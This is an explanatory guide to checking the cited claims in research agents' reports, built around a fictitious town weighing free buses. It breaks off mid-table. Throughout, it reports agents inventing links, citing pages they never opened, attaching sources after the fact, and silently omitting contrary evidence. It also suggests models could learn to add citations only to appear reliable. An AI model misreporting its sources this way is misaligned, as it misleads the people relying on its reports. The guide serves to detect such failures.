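# How to verify the claims of autonomous research agents when readers do not open the sources

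## What a research agent's report contains and how it can mislead

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human direction. Companies usually sell it as "deep research". In their survey *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide such a system into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. A simpler chatbot with search looks something up and replies, while a research agent searches many times, changes its queries as it learns, and produces a long document with many citations so that readers can check the text against its sources. OpenAI's short user guide, *Deep research*, advises people to validate the key claims and inspect the citations once the report is done. Checking is slow, and Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main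 burden is tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

The example used throughout is fictitious, including its sources and figures. A town of 90,000 people is considering whether to stop charging bus fares, and a town council member asks a research agent for a report on the question. The report contains 200 individually checkable claims. The agent cited 60 distinct sources for 160 of the claims and gave no citation for the other 40. The council member's vote depends on ten of the 200 claims, including how much fares bring in each year, how much they cost to collect, how ridership changed in towns that dropped fares, and how many of the new passengers used to drive.

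### From question to report

The agent first plans its research by breaking the question into narrower queries, such as what free buses cost elsewhere and what happened to ridership. Shi and colleagues distinguish parallel planning, in which the agent writes all its queries at once, from sequential planning, in which each query builds on earlier answers, and tree-based planning, in which the agent explores several lines and drops the weak ones. Queries written all at once cannot reflect what the agent finds later. In ChatGPT, the user sees a proposed plan and can change it before the research starts, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. It is easy to widen the question at this stage. If no query covers where the new bus passengers came from, the report may well contain nothing about it.

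Research agents search for pages and open them in separate steps, but a finished report rarely shows which pages the agent opened. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a search tool that returns a title, a web address and a snippet for each of the top results, and a fetch tool that returns the text of a page. An agent can therefore cite a page without having opened it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* and describe one way this can happen. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that writes the report can call up a numbered list of titles and addresses and cite a page based on its title alone.

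Agents seldom keep whole pages because pages are long. MS-Agent, another of the three systems, leaves only pages under 2,000 characters unchanged. It sends up to 50,000 characters of each longer page to a separate, smaller model, which returns a summary with key excerpts. AI-Q receives excerpts from its search service, along with a single answer covering the top three results. Many systems also filter out passages that look irrelevant, but Shi and colleagues warn that heavy filtering can remove useful or even correct information.

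The agent takes notes on this material. *DAGent* (2026) includes an instruction to keep a running "Fact Sheet" of facts, figures, dates and sources for the final report. Other systems divide the work. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract information, an aggregator combines it into a mini-report for each task, and a writer composes the final text from the mini-reports, which are two steps removed from the original pages.

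Some designers regard this shrinking as the whole purpose of search. "The essence of search is compression," Anthropic's engineers wrote in a 2025 account of Claude's research feature, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In their system, subagents condensed what they found for a lead agent. The system cut off the lead agent's working memory beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent saved its plan separately so that it wouldn't be lost. Shi and colleagues describe a more drastic method, MEM1, which writes a compact summary after every step and discards everything that came earlier.

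The agent then merges its notes, resolves or passes over the disagreements between them, and writes up the result in even prose. Hirsch and colleagues compare how information passes through these systems to a game of telephone. A qualification can drop out when the system truncates a page, a model summarizes it, an aggregator merges notes, old context disappears, or the writer tidies a sentence. "Ridership rose by a fifth in the one district that also got new buses" can reach the council member as "ridership rose by a fifth".

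Research agents add citations at different stages, depending on their design. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. A model may write its answer first and then look for sources to support it. It may read retrieved pages, write, and then run a new search for support. Or it may produce text and citations together. Anthropic's system has a dedicated citation agent. According to *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, this agent goes through the documents and the report after the research has ended and decides where citations belong.

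Some systems add a reviewer agent that criticizes the draft. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often has the same evidence as the writer. Such a reviewer can check whether the draft agrees with the notes, but it will tend to miss mistakes in the notes themselves.

### Claims, citations, sources and inferences

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts from the "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a person can interpret once they know the time it refers to. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is. Similarly, a reader can't check "it rose by a fifth" in the bus report without knowing what rose, where and when.

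A citation links a claim to a source, which is a page or document. The 160 cited claims in the bus report share 60 sources, an average of about 2.7 claims per source, or more if some claims cite several sources. A single bad source can therefore undermine several claims.

The 40 uncited claims differ in whether they rely on a citation elsewhere in the report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four sentences about solar cells. One gives a laboratory efficiency above 45% and has a citation. The next attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductor materials and relies on the citation in the sentence before it. A claim in the following paragraph, that higher efficiency will reduce the land solar farms need, relies on the same source. The remaining claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no cited or implied source.

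Claims also differ in kind. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label each one as a reported input, an assumption, an inference, a recommendation or a qualification. Inferences need particular care because the agent often supplies them itself and no source contains them. Suppose the bus report gives the town's fare income as $2.4 million a year and the cost of collecting fares as $300,000, each with a sound citation. It concludes that free buses would cost the town $2.1 million a year, a figure that could easily decide a vote. The subtraction is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the town will need no extra buses for its extra passengers, and a reader who opens both sources will find nothing wrong with either.

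### Four questions about a report

To decide whether to rely on the bus report, a reader needs to know whether its sources exist, whether they support its claims, whether they are good, and whether the evidence is complete. A report can fail on any one of these even if it does well on the other three.

A cited source may not exist. The report could cover the evidence fairly and have sound, supporting sources for 159 of its 160 cited claims, but support its claim about ridership with an article that nobody wrote, given a plausible title and attributed to a real journal. The other questions do not arise for that claim, because a missing source cannot support anything. Wallat and colleagues consider invented sources relatively easy to spot and associate them especially with early chatbots that had no search. The problem has not gone away, however, and Hirsch and colleagues, working with systems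 from 2026, still compare the cited web addresses with a log of what the agent retrieved, in case it made one up.

A failure of support, where a source exists but does not back the claim, is harder to see. Suppose every source in the bus report is real, and the agent cites a careful evaluation by a transport ministry for the claim that free buses cut car traffic by 12%. The evaluation does contain the 12% figure, but as the increase in bus trips. A reader who checks only that the link works and that the ministry is reputable will miss the error.

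Actual cases are often subtler, because a source supports a claim only if, read in context, it backs everything the claim contains. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, an agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, and added that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release includes the $1 billion figure but not the percentage. Under the checking instructions that Wu and colleagues use, a source that backs only one component of a claim gives it partial support. They also describe a report on removing alcohol from wine that gave the equipment and temperatures for one technique but cited a study of another. Because both techniques remove alcohol, the citation looks right at a glance.

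A source may also back a claim word for word and still be a poor reason to believe it. The bus report might take its figure for the cost of collecting fares from a leaflet by a consultancy that sells free-bus schemes to towns. The leaflet exists and contains the figure, and the report leaves out nothing important, but the council member is still relying on a seller's estimate.

Readers cannot check a report's completeness by opening the pages it cites. Suppose the report cites three solid evaluations, all of which found that ridership rose after fares were abolished. A fourth evaluation, just as solid, found that most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle and that car traffic hardly changed. Perhaps the agent never found it, or a filter discarded it as off topic. All 160 cited claims pass inspection, and the council member votes believing that free buses will take cars off the road.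 The agent has made a silent omission, meaning that it left out evidence that would change the reader's conclusion and did not say so. A reader can notice this only by knowing something that is not in the report.

### Support, truth and source use

None of the four questions is directly about whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues say that a source P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They do not judge whether s is a fact, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

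Whether a claim is true and whether its cited source supports it are separate questions. Suppose a bus company's website misprints last year's trips as 4.1 million when the number was 1.4 million. If the agent copies the misprint and cites the page, the claim is fully supported but false. If the agent writes 1.4 million and cites the company's timetable, the claim is true but unsupported. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The verdict on the citation may draw only on the cited pages, so a good page found later does not make up for a bad citation. The verdict on the fact may use any evidence the checker has gathered. If a page can't be obtained, that does not count against the claim.

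A source can support a claim even if the reader must do some reasoning to connect them. Rashkin and colleagues consider a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that all the times refer to the theatrical editions. Careful people will sometimes disagree about how much a reader may fill in before the claim is no longer supported by the source and is instead the agent's own inference.

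A separate issue is source use, meaning whether the agent derived the claim from the cited source or attached the source afterwards. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and cited the page because it agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The citation looks the same in both cases. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found post-rationalization in models trained specifically to search, so the problem is not confined to older systems.

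Wallat and colleagues reserve "citation faithfulness" for citations where the source both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Other researchers use "faithfulness" for support alone, as this report does. Citation faithfulness here means the degree to which the cited sources support the claims attached to them. Whether those sources influenced the claims is a separate question, which this report calls source use.

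A citation can be accurate even if the agent found the page after settling on the claim. That seems to matter little for a fact like the capital of Germany, and human scholars also look up references for things they already know. It matters more for the bus report. An agent that has already settled on "free buses reduce car traffic" and then looks for a matching page is likely to find one if any exists, and has little reason to consider the evaluation that found otherwise. The council member could not tell from the citation whether the agent had weighed any evidence. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where complex documents make support hard to test and misplaced trust can do serious harm. Because the finished text looks the same whether or not the agent used the source to reach its claim, they conjecture that judging source use takes both the citations and a record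 of the process that produced them.

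## How seldom readers check, and what citations do to their trust

Citations let people check a report, but only if they open the sources. Researchers have measured how often people open them mainly by recording clicks, and mostly on answers far shorter than the bus report.

### Clicks on short answers

Google puts an AI-written summary with a few source links above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

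The 1% is probably a little too low as a measure of interest in the sources. Pew re-ran the searches in April to see what the summaries cited and counted only the first three links in each. It would therefore have missed clicks on later links or on links that had changed. Many of the answers may also have needed no checking. The typical summary was 67 words long, and someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to check the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same records and found that the drop in clicks on ordinary results remained after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits. It makes no causal claim, because Google decides which searches get a summary and people might have left those pages quickly anyway.

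People say they are more willing to click than this. Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative UK sample for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-like search. These figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's 1%, because Ipsos counted people instead of visits and recorded what they said they would do.

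In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems and evaluated the accuracy of the answers, with no instructions about the references. Participants used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered the mouse over about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and they faced no consequences for getting an answer wrong, but they mostly judged accuracy without looking at the sources.

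Readers can check an answer without clicking its citations. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly and found that the most common way of verifying an answer was to look for more information elsewhere online. Only 39 said they never verify answers, and only 14 said they always do. These replies are compatible with very low click rates, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check.

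### Clicks on long reports

The closest evidence on long, cited reports comes from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs of more than 200,000 queries to two of Asta's tools. One of them, ScholarQA, answers scientific questions with multi-section reports. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper and a link to a page about it.

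Users left about 19 reports in 20 without opening the page of any cited paper. They followed at least one link to a cited paper from 5.5% of the reports that a language model had rated as high quality, and from 3.8% of those it had rated as low quality. The median session lasted eight minutes, and a report typically took about two minutes to arrive, which left little time to read papers.

These figures understate checking, because a user can compare a claim with the excerpts on the card without following the link. Clicks on the cards rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth, so people seem to learn that the cards are useful. However, a card is a weaker check than the paper, because the system chooses the excerpts and may omit a qualification that comes two paragraphs later, such as the fact that new buses arrived along with free fares.

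Asta's users are mostly looking for scientific papers, and the logs cover only people who agreed to share their data. A council member with a vote coming up might check sources more, or might have less practice in checking them. Comparable public data on clicks or reading do not seem to exist for general research agents that search the open web.

### What citations do to trust

A citation that nobody opens can still affect how people judge an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people from an online research panel. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one, or five citations, depending on their group. Some saw "valid" citations, which the researchers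 found by searching Google for the text of the finished answer, so the pages were relevant but did not necessarily support every statement. Others saw web addresses taken at random from citations for earlier participants' questions.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Answers without citations already averaged 7.73, which left little room for a large effect. The comparison between zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

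The website recorded a check whenever a participant held the mouse over a citation, which revealed the address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and they trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues assigned the citations at random but let participants decide whether to check them, so distrust could easily have led to the checking rather than the reverse. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means monitoring them less. A difficult question could also cause both the doubt and the check. To find out whether checking itself reduces trust, an experimenter would have to pick participants at random and make them check.

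Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite correlation in a much larger study of 4,927 US adults. People who trusted AI search results more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. Evidently, people can click out of interest as well as suspicion. The Ipsos survey suggests that not clicking is also ambiguous, since about a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted a source, and about a third when they completely trusted it.

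Li and Aral's main result comes from a randomized comparison and is easier to interpret. They showed participants real answers from Google's AI summaries to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime, with or without reference links. The links made people more trusting of the answers and more willing to share them. Broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding's participants did respond to bad citations, perhaps because readers can see that a web address is from an unrelated topic without opening it, but have to click a link to find out that it is dead. If the people who rate answers during training react as Li and Aral's participants did, a model could learn to add citations just to make its answers look reliable.

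At least one experiment found that sources made little difference. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions had source icons below the answer, some had a confidence rating, and some had neither. Source icons had at most a small effect, and ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between any two versions. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the icons. It leaves some doubt about how much citations raise trust in ordinary use.

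In the same experiment, participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones by reading the answer alone. On average, they rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times higher than the correct one.

### When skipping the sources is reasonable

Nobody could check everything, and for most questions it would be a waste of time. Opening a source is worthwhile if the harm from relying on a false claim, multiplied by the chance that the claim is false and that the check would reveal it, outweighs the effort. If the bus report mentions the year a foreign town abolished fares, and nothing in the vote depends on that year, the council member can leave it unchecked, particularly if the source is a long document in another language. The share of new passengers who used to drive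 is more worth checking, because if it is wrong, the council member's town may spend $2 million a year on a policy that does not reduce traffic.

People say they take stakes into account. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said they double-check when a subject is important or high-stakes, and 52% said they check before passing information on to others. But respondents were on average neutral about the statement that they check only when something seems obviously false, so a good number agreed. This is a poor rule for research reports, because a claim that free buses cut car traffic by 12% does not seem obviously false, and neither did the drug dose to most people who saw it.

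It is also reasonable to skip a source if somebody competent has already checked it. A council member who receives a report from a reputable firm will probably assume that somebody has. However, the people expected to check sources often assume that someone else has done it. *GhostCite* (2026) includes a small survey of researchers in which 39 of 94 authors said they copy ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among 30 peer reviewers, 77% said they do not check references thoroughly.

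### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with 45 citations on how companies use AI to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the citations were accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had altered titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

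Unsupported claims were a more serious problem than wrong titles, because a reader can often find the right page despite a wrong title. GPTZero judged that 14 of the 33 sources it could identify did not support the case study attached to them. KPMG's report described a Japanese railway company using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the best match for the citation was a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another case study cited a source in which the "agents" were people.

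GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and it counts a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, which not everyone would. But the organizations in the case studies also objected. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said the claims about them were untrue or misleading. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

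GPTZero suspects that the errors arose because someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents and nobody checked the results. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system involved and the extent of its use remain unconfirmed. The firm, which has more than 250,000 employees, published dozens of faulty citations, and GPTZero published its findings more than seven months later.

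By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Someone who received one of the false case studies from a chatbot and opened the citation would have found a professional-looking KPMG document containing the same case study. To discover the error, they would also have had to follow KPMG's own citation and find that no press release existed under the cited title.

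## Separating the claims and confirming that the sources exist

To check the bus report, a person or program must first list its claims, each with the sources meant to support it. It makes sense to check whether those sources exist only after this step.

### Turning prose into claims

Suppose the report cites an evaluation of free buses in Eastmere, another fictitious town, for this sentence: "Abolishing fares in 2022 raised Eastmere's ridership by 21% within a year, and most of the new passengers used to drive." According to the evaluation, the date and the 21% are correct, but half of the rise came from new routes, and most new passengers used to walk or cycle. The sentence therefore contains two errors, but how many a checker finds depends on how it splits the sentence.

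| Resulting claims | Number of claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 1, or 0 if the checker is satisfied by the 21% |
| Eastmere abolished fares in 2022; this raised ridership by 21% within a year; most new passengers used to drive | 3 | 2 |
| Eastmere has buses; it once charged fares; it abolished them; it did so in 2022; ridership rose; the rise was 21%; the rise took a year; most new passengers used to drive | 8 | 1 |

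The finest split has an error rate of only 12.5%, partly because it adds trivial claims to the list. It also lists the end of fares and the rise in ridership as separate claims, which leaves out the false claim that one caused the other. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, warns that aggressive splitting can remove context.

Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model that treated a multipart statement as a single unit tended to accept it on partial evidence. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then further, down to "California exists".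 They ran several extraction methods on the same 396 chatbot answers and assessed between 7,420 and 27,717 claims per method. Error rates from two checkers are therefore hard to compare unless both split text in the same way. For the bus report, a workable rule is to split a sentence wherever a source could support one part but not another, and to keep any statement about cause whole.

Each claim must also keep its meaning when it stands alone. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a language model to discard unverifiable material, work out what ambiguous words refer to, and then split the sentence into claims. It puts added context in square brackets so readers can see which words were not in the original. About 99% of its claims followed from the original text, and together they covered about 88% of the verifiable details. If the context does not settle an ambiguity, Claimify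 drops the sentence. Someone checking the bus report should instead set such sentences aside for a person to read, because a vague sentence may still influence the vote.

Removing context from a claim can change the verdict. In one of their examples, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may judge it false after finding that he opposes regulation of AI. Numeric claims also depend on context. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) defines a numeric claim as one tied to a specific entity and period, and Wu and colleagues tell their checker to preserve conditions, dates and denominators.

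### Matching citations to claims

Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage that makes several claims. *ResearcherBench* (2025) assigns a citation to a claim only if the citation directly follows the claim, so the earlier claims count as uncited. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) also accepts sources cited within a set number of sentences before or after the claim. The first rule can make a well-sourced report appear poorly sourced, while the second can match a claim to an unrelated source.

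Han and colleagues use meaning instead of distance to decide which citations might apply to a sentence. A model identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on, and their citations become its candidate sources. The claim passes only if one of those sources supports it. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the checker must also look forwards from the earlier sentences to find it. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) does this by recording which sentences before and after a citation rely on the same source. It also divides sentences with several citations, so that each source is checked only against its own part. In a test on eight scientific manuscripts, it assigned claims to citations correctly 86% of the time, so a citation that appears to fail is worth checking again.

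### Testing whether a source exists

The bus report has 60 sources for its 160 cited claims, so confirming that the sources exist takes only 60 checks. A program can request each page and read the web server's status code. A code of 200 means the server delivered a page, 404 means it found nothing at that address, and 403 means it refused the request.

Many publishers block automated visitors, so programs that check links are often refused. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a real browser to open 600 links that had given a program an unclear result. Of these, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or another barrier on a working site, and only 11% were dead. A person should therefore open blocked pages by hand before drawing any conclusion.

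If a link is dead, the checker can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. A copy shows that something once existed at that address, and the checker can usually read it instead. If there is no copy, the agent may have invented the address or miscopied a real one, so it is worth searching for the title before giving up.

A link that opens may still lead to the wrong document, so the title, author and date need checking too. Mocan and colleagues compare references with three scholarly databases and label each one validated, unvalidatable or suspicious. A reference is suspicious if, for example, its title and authors do not match. Many of the bus report's sources, such as council papers and local news stories, would not be in those databases.

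A scholarly reference can be real even if a search for its title finds no match. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the titles of 111 million references in scientific papers. Some real references failed to match because they pointed to non-academic sources or because the software had misread their titles. Since such failures predate chatbots, Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase above the earlier rate as invented. They estimate that four collections of papers contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, but their method cannot identify them individually.

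### How many links fail

Rao and colleagues applied the link and archive tests to two sets of answers. The first came from two research agents and eight models with search, which answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The paper reports 53,090 links for this set, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and the pooled percentages fit the smaller number. The second set contained 168,021 links from three models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields.

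In the first set, 5% to 18% of each system's links did not resolve, meaning that they returned an error or failed to connect. Rao and colleagues left out HTTP 403 refusals. They call a link hallucinated if it did not resolve and had no archived copy, which was true of 3% to 13% of each system's links. At those rates, two to eight of the bus report's 60 sources would be suspect.

Such links made up 10.7% of the two research agents' combined links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search. This is only weak evidence that research agents in general invent more links, because almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of most of the models with search. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

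In the second set, 8.2% of links did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it could vary more within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its links failed at twice the rate.

Rao and colleagues also built a small program, urlhealth, that tests links and looks up dead ones in the archive. They let the three models use it to correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad.

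These are large improvements for a check that takes little effort. However, the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links the three main models proposed, mostly because of blocking and similar obstacles. The experiment also measured only whether links worked. A model could replace a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim, and this would count as a success.

### What a missing archive record proves

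A dead link with no archived copy is more likely to be invented if the archive has saved most real pages. Suppose half of a report's dead links are invented and half once led to real pages. If the archive has copies of 80% of the real pages, a dead link without a copy has an 83% chance of being invented (1 ÷ 1.2). If it has copies of only 35%, the chance is 61% (1 ÷ 1.65).

Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, found archived copies for between 35% and 90% of web addresses, depending on where they drew their sample. Coverage may be much lower for pages that have since vanished. The Internet Archive reports that the Wayback Machine has preserved only about 15% of the vanished pages in a Pew sample. With coverage that low, a missing record would raise the chance that the source was invented only slightly above one half.

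Rao and colleagues' data suggest that archive coverage is better for the pages research agents cite. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy. The archive therefore covered at least that share of the vanished pages this agent cited, and more if some of the links without a copy were invented.

A pattern across many dead links is stronger evidence than any single one. Four of the OpenAI models with search produced roughly 109 dead links in total, and none had an archived copy. If most of those pages had existed, archives would almost certainly have copies of some of them. It is much more likely that the models invented the links or garbled the addresses, though this does not prove that they did so for any particular link.

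It is doubtful that Rao and colleagues' rates are lower bounds, as they describe them. Leaving out blocked links could hide some invented sources, but real pages that the archive never saved are counted as invented, which pushes the rates up. Such unsaved pages are probably becoming more common, because news publishers have begun to block the archive for fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including those of the New York Times and USA Today, deny access to the archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, more than 340 local news sites now restrict it. A missing record is therefore weaker evidence of invention for a recent local news story on free buses than for an old government page.

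### The 40 uncited claims

Forty of the bus report's 200 claims have no citation, so a checker that follows only citations would miss them. Listing these claims separately solves the problem. *ReportBench* (2025) extracts the cited statements first and then looks for other specific, verifiable assertions. It sensibly excludes common knowledge, but it also excludes analysis. In the bus report, that would leave out the claim that free buses would cost the town $2.1 million a year, which the agent calculated from two cited figures.

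Suppose 14 of the 40 claims rely on a citation in a nearby sentence. The checker can test them against that source at the same time as the cited claims. Another 16 are inferences from cited claims. For these, the checker should first confirm the cited claims and then examine the reasoning, including any unstated assumptions. For example, if the fare income is wrong, the $2.1 million is wrong too, even if the subtraction is correct.

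The remaining ten claims have no source in the report, so the checker has to look for evidence independently. The agent's record of retrieved pages, if available, is a good place to start. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) search all the retrieved pages when a cited source does not support a claim, to check whether the agent merely cited the wrong page. The same search could show where an uncited claim came from.

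Extracted claims need to keep more of their context when they are checked by an outside search, because no citation limits where the checker looks. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a text calls someone named Miller "the architect" of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim is only that Miller has been described as an architect, a search could wrongly confirm it with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

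If the search finds nothing, the claim is unverified, which is different from false. Haque and colleagues count such claims separately from those missing from their cited sources. If one of the ten claims that decide the council member's vote is unverified, they should treat the answer as unknown and find out before voting.

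## Testing automatically whether a source supports a claim

Even if all 60 of the bus report's sources exist, they may not support the 160 claims that cite them, and checking takes more reading than most people will do. An automated checker is a program, usually a language model, that decides whether a source supports a claim. It can check 160 claims in minutes, but it makes mistakes, so a reader needs some idea of how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

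### The test step by step

To check the claim that most of Eastmere's new bus passengers used to drive, the checker first fetches the cited evaluation of Eastmere's free buses and extracts its text. If the page doesn't load, the checker should record the claim as unchecked and keep it in the total. Rao and colleagues warn that support scores overstate reliability if nobody has first looked for invented links. Suppose ten of the 160 claims cite pages that won't open, and the sources support 105 of the others. Confirmed support is then 66%, but a checker that silently drops the ten claims will report 70%.

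The evaluation may be 80 pages long, so the checker then looks for the relevant passages. It splits the text into pieces, ranks them by similarity to the claim, and gives the best few to the judge. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used the top five. Giving the judge the whole document takes more computation but avoids the risk of picking the wrong pieces. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 real requests for financial research, tells its auditing model to treat search snippets only as leads and to read the full source before reaching a verdict.

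The next step is to decide what to ask the judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used three grades for answers from 45 entries to TREC, a long-running US programme that evaluates search systems. "Full support" means that the source backs everything in the statement, "partial support" that it backs some parts, and "no support" that it backs none. The instructions tell the judge to check all the information, because fluent text may contain slight inaccuracies. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates support from relevance, so that a page does not pass just for being on the right topic. For example, a calculus textbook is relevant to the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but does not support it, because the textbook defines the series as infinite.

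"No support" can mean either that the source doesn't address the claim or that it contradicts it. The Eastmere evaluation contradicts the claim, because it reports that most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle. If it hadn't covered how they used to travel, the checker would have found only a gap. The checker should record which of the two it found, because a contradiction is much more serious.

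Finally, the judge must quote the words it based its verdict on. *AgenticFinBench* stores an excerpt and its location for each piece of evidence. A program can then search the source for the excerpt and reject the verdict if the words aren't there, which catches a judge that answered from memory. The excerpt also lets a person review a verdict in seconds. Even if the excerpt is in the source, the judge may have misread it. A judge that finds nothing has nothing to quote, so a flag for missing support is harder to confirm than one that quotes a contradicting sentence.

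### Citation recall and precision

Two measures turn these verdicts into scores for a whole report. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to. Leaving claims uncited lowers recall, and adding irrelevant citations lowers precision. Here are both for five claims that all need a citation:

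| Claim | Cited sources | Do they support it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's fares brought in $2.4 million last year | Council accounts | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Eastmere abolished fares in 2022 | Evaluation; tourist guide | Yes, but the guide doesn't mention fares | 1 of 2 |
| Ridership rose by 21% in Eastmere and 8% in neighbouring Northwick | Evaluation; Northwick bus statistics | Yes, each covers one town | 2 of 2 |
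| Most of Eastmere's new passengers used to drive | Evaluation | No | 0 of 1 |
| The town's ticket machines will need replacing by 2029 | None | No | None |

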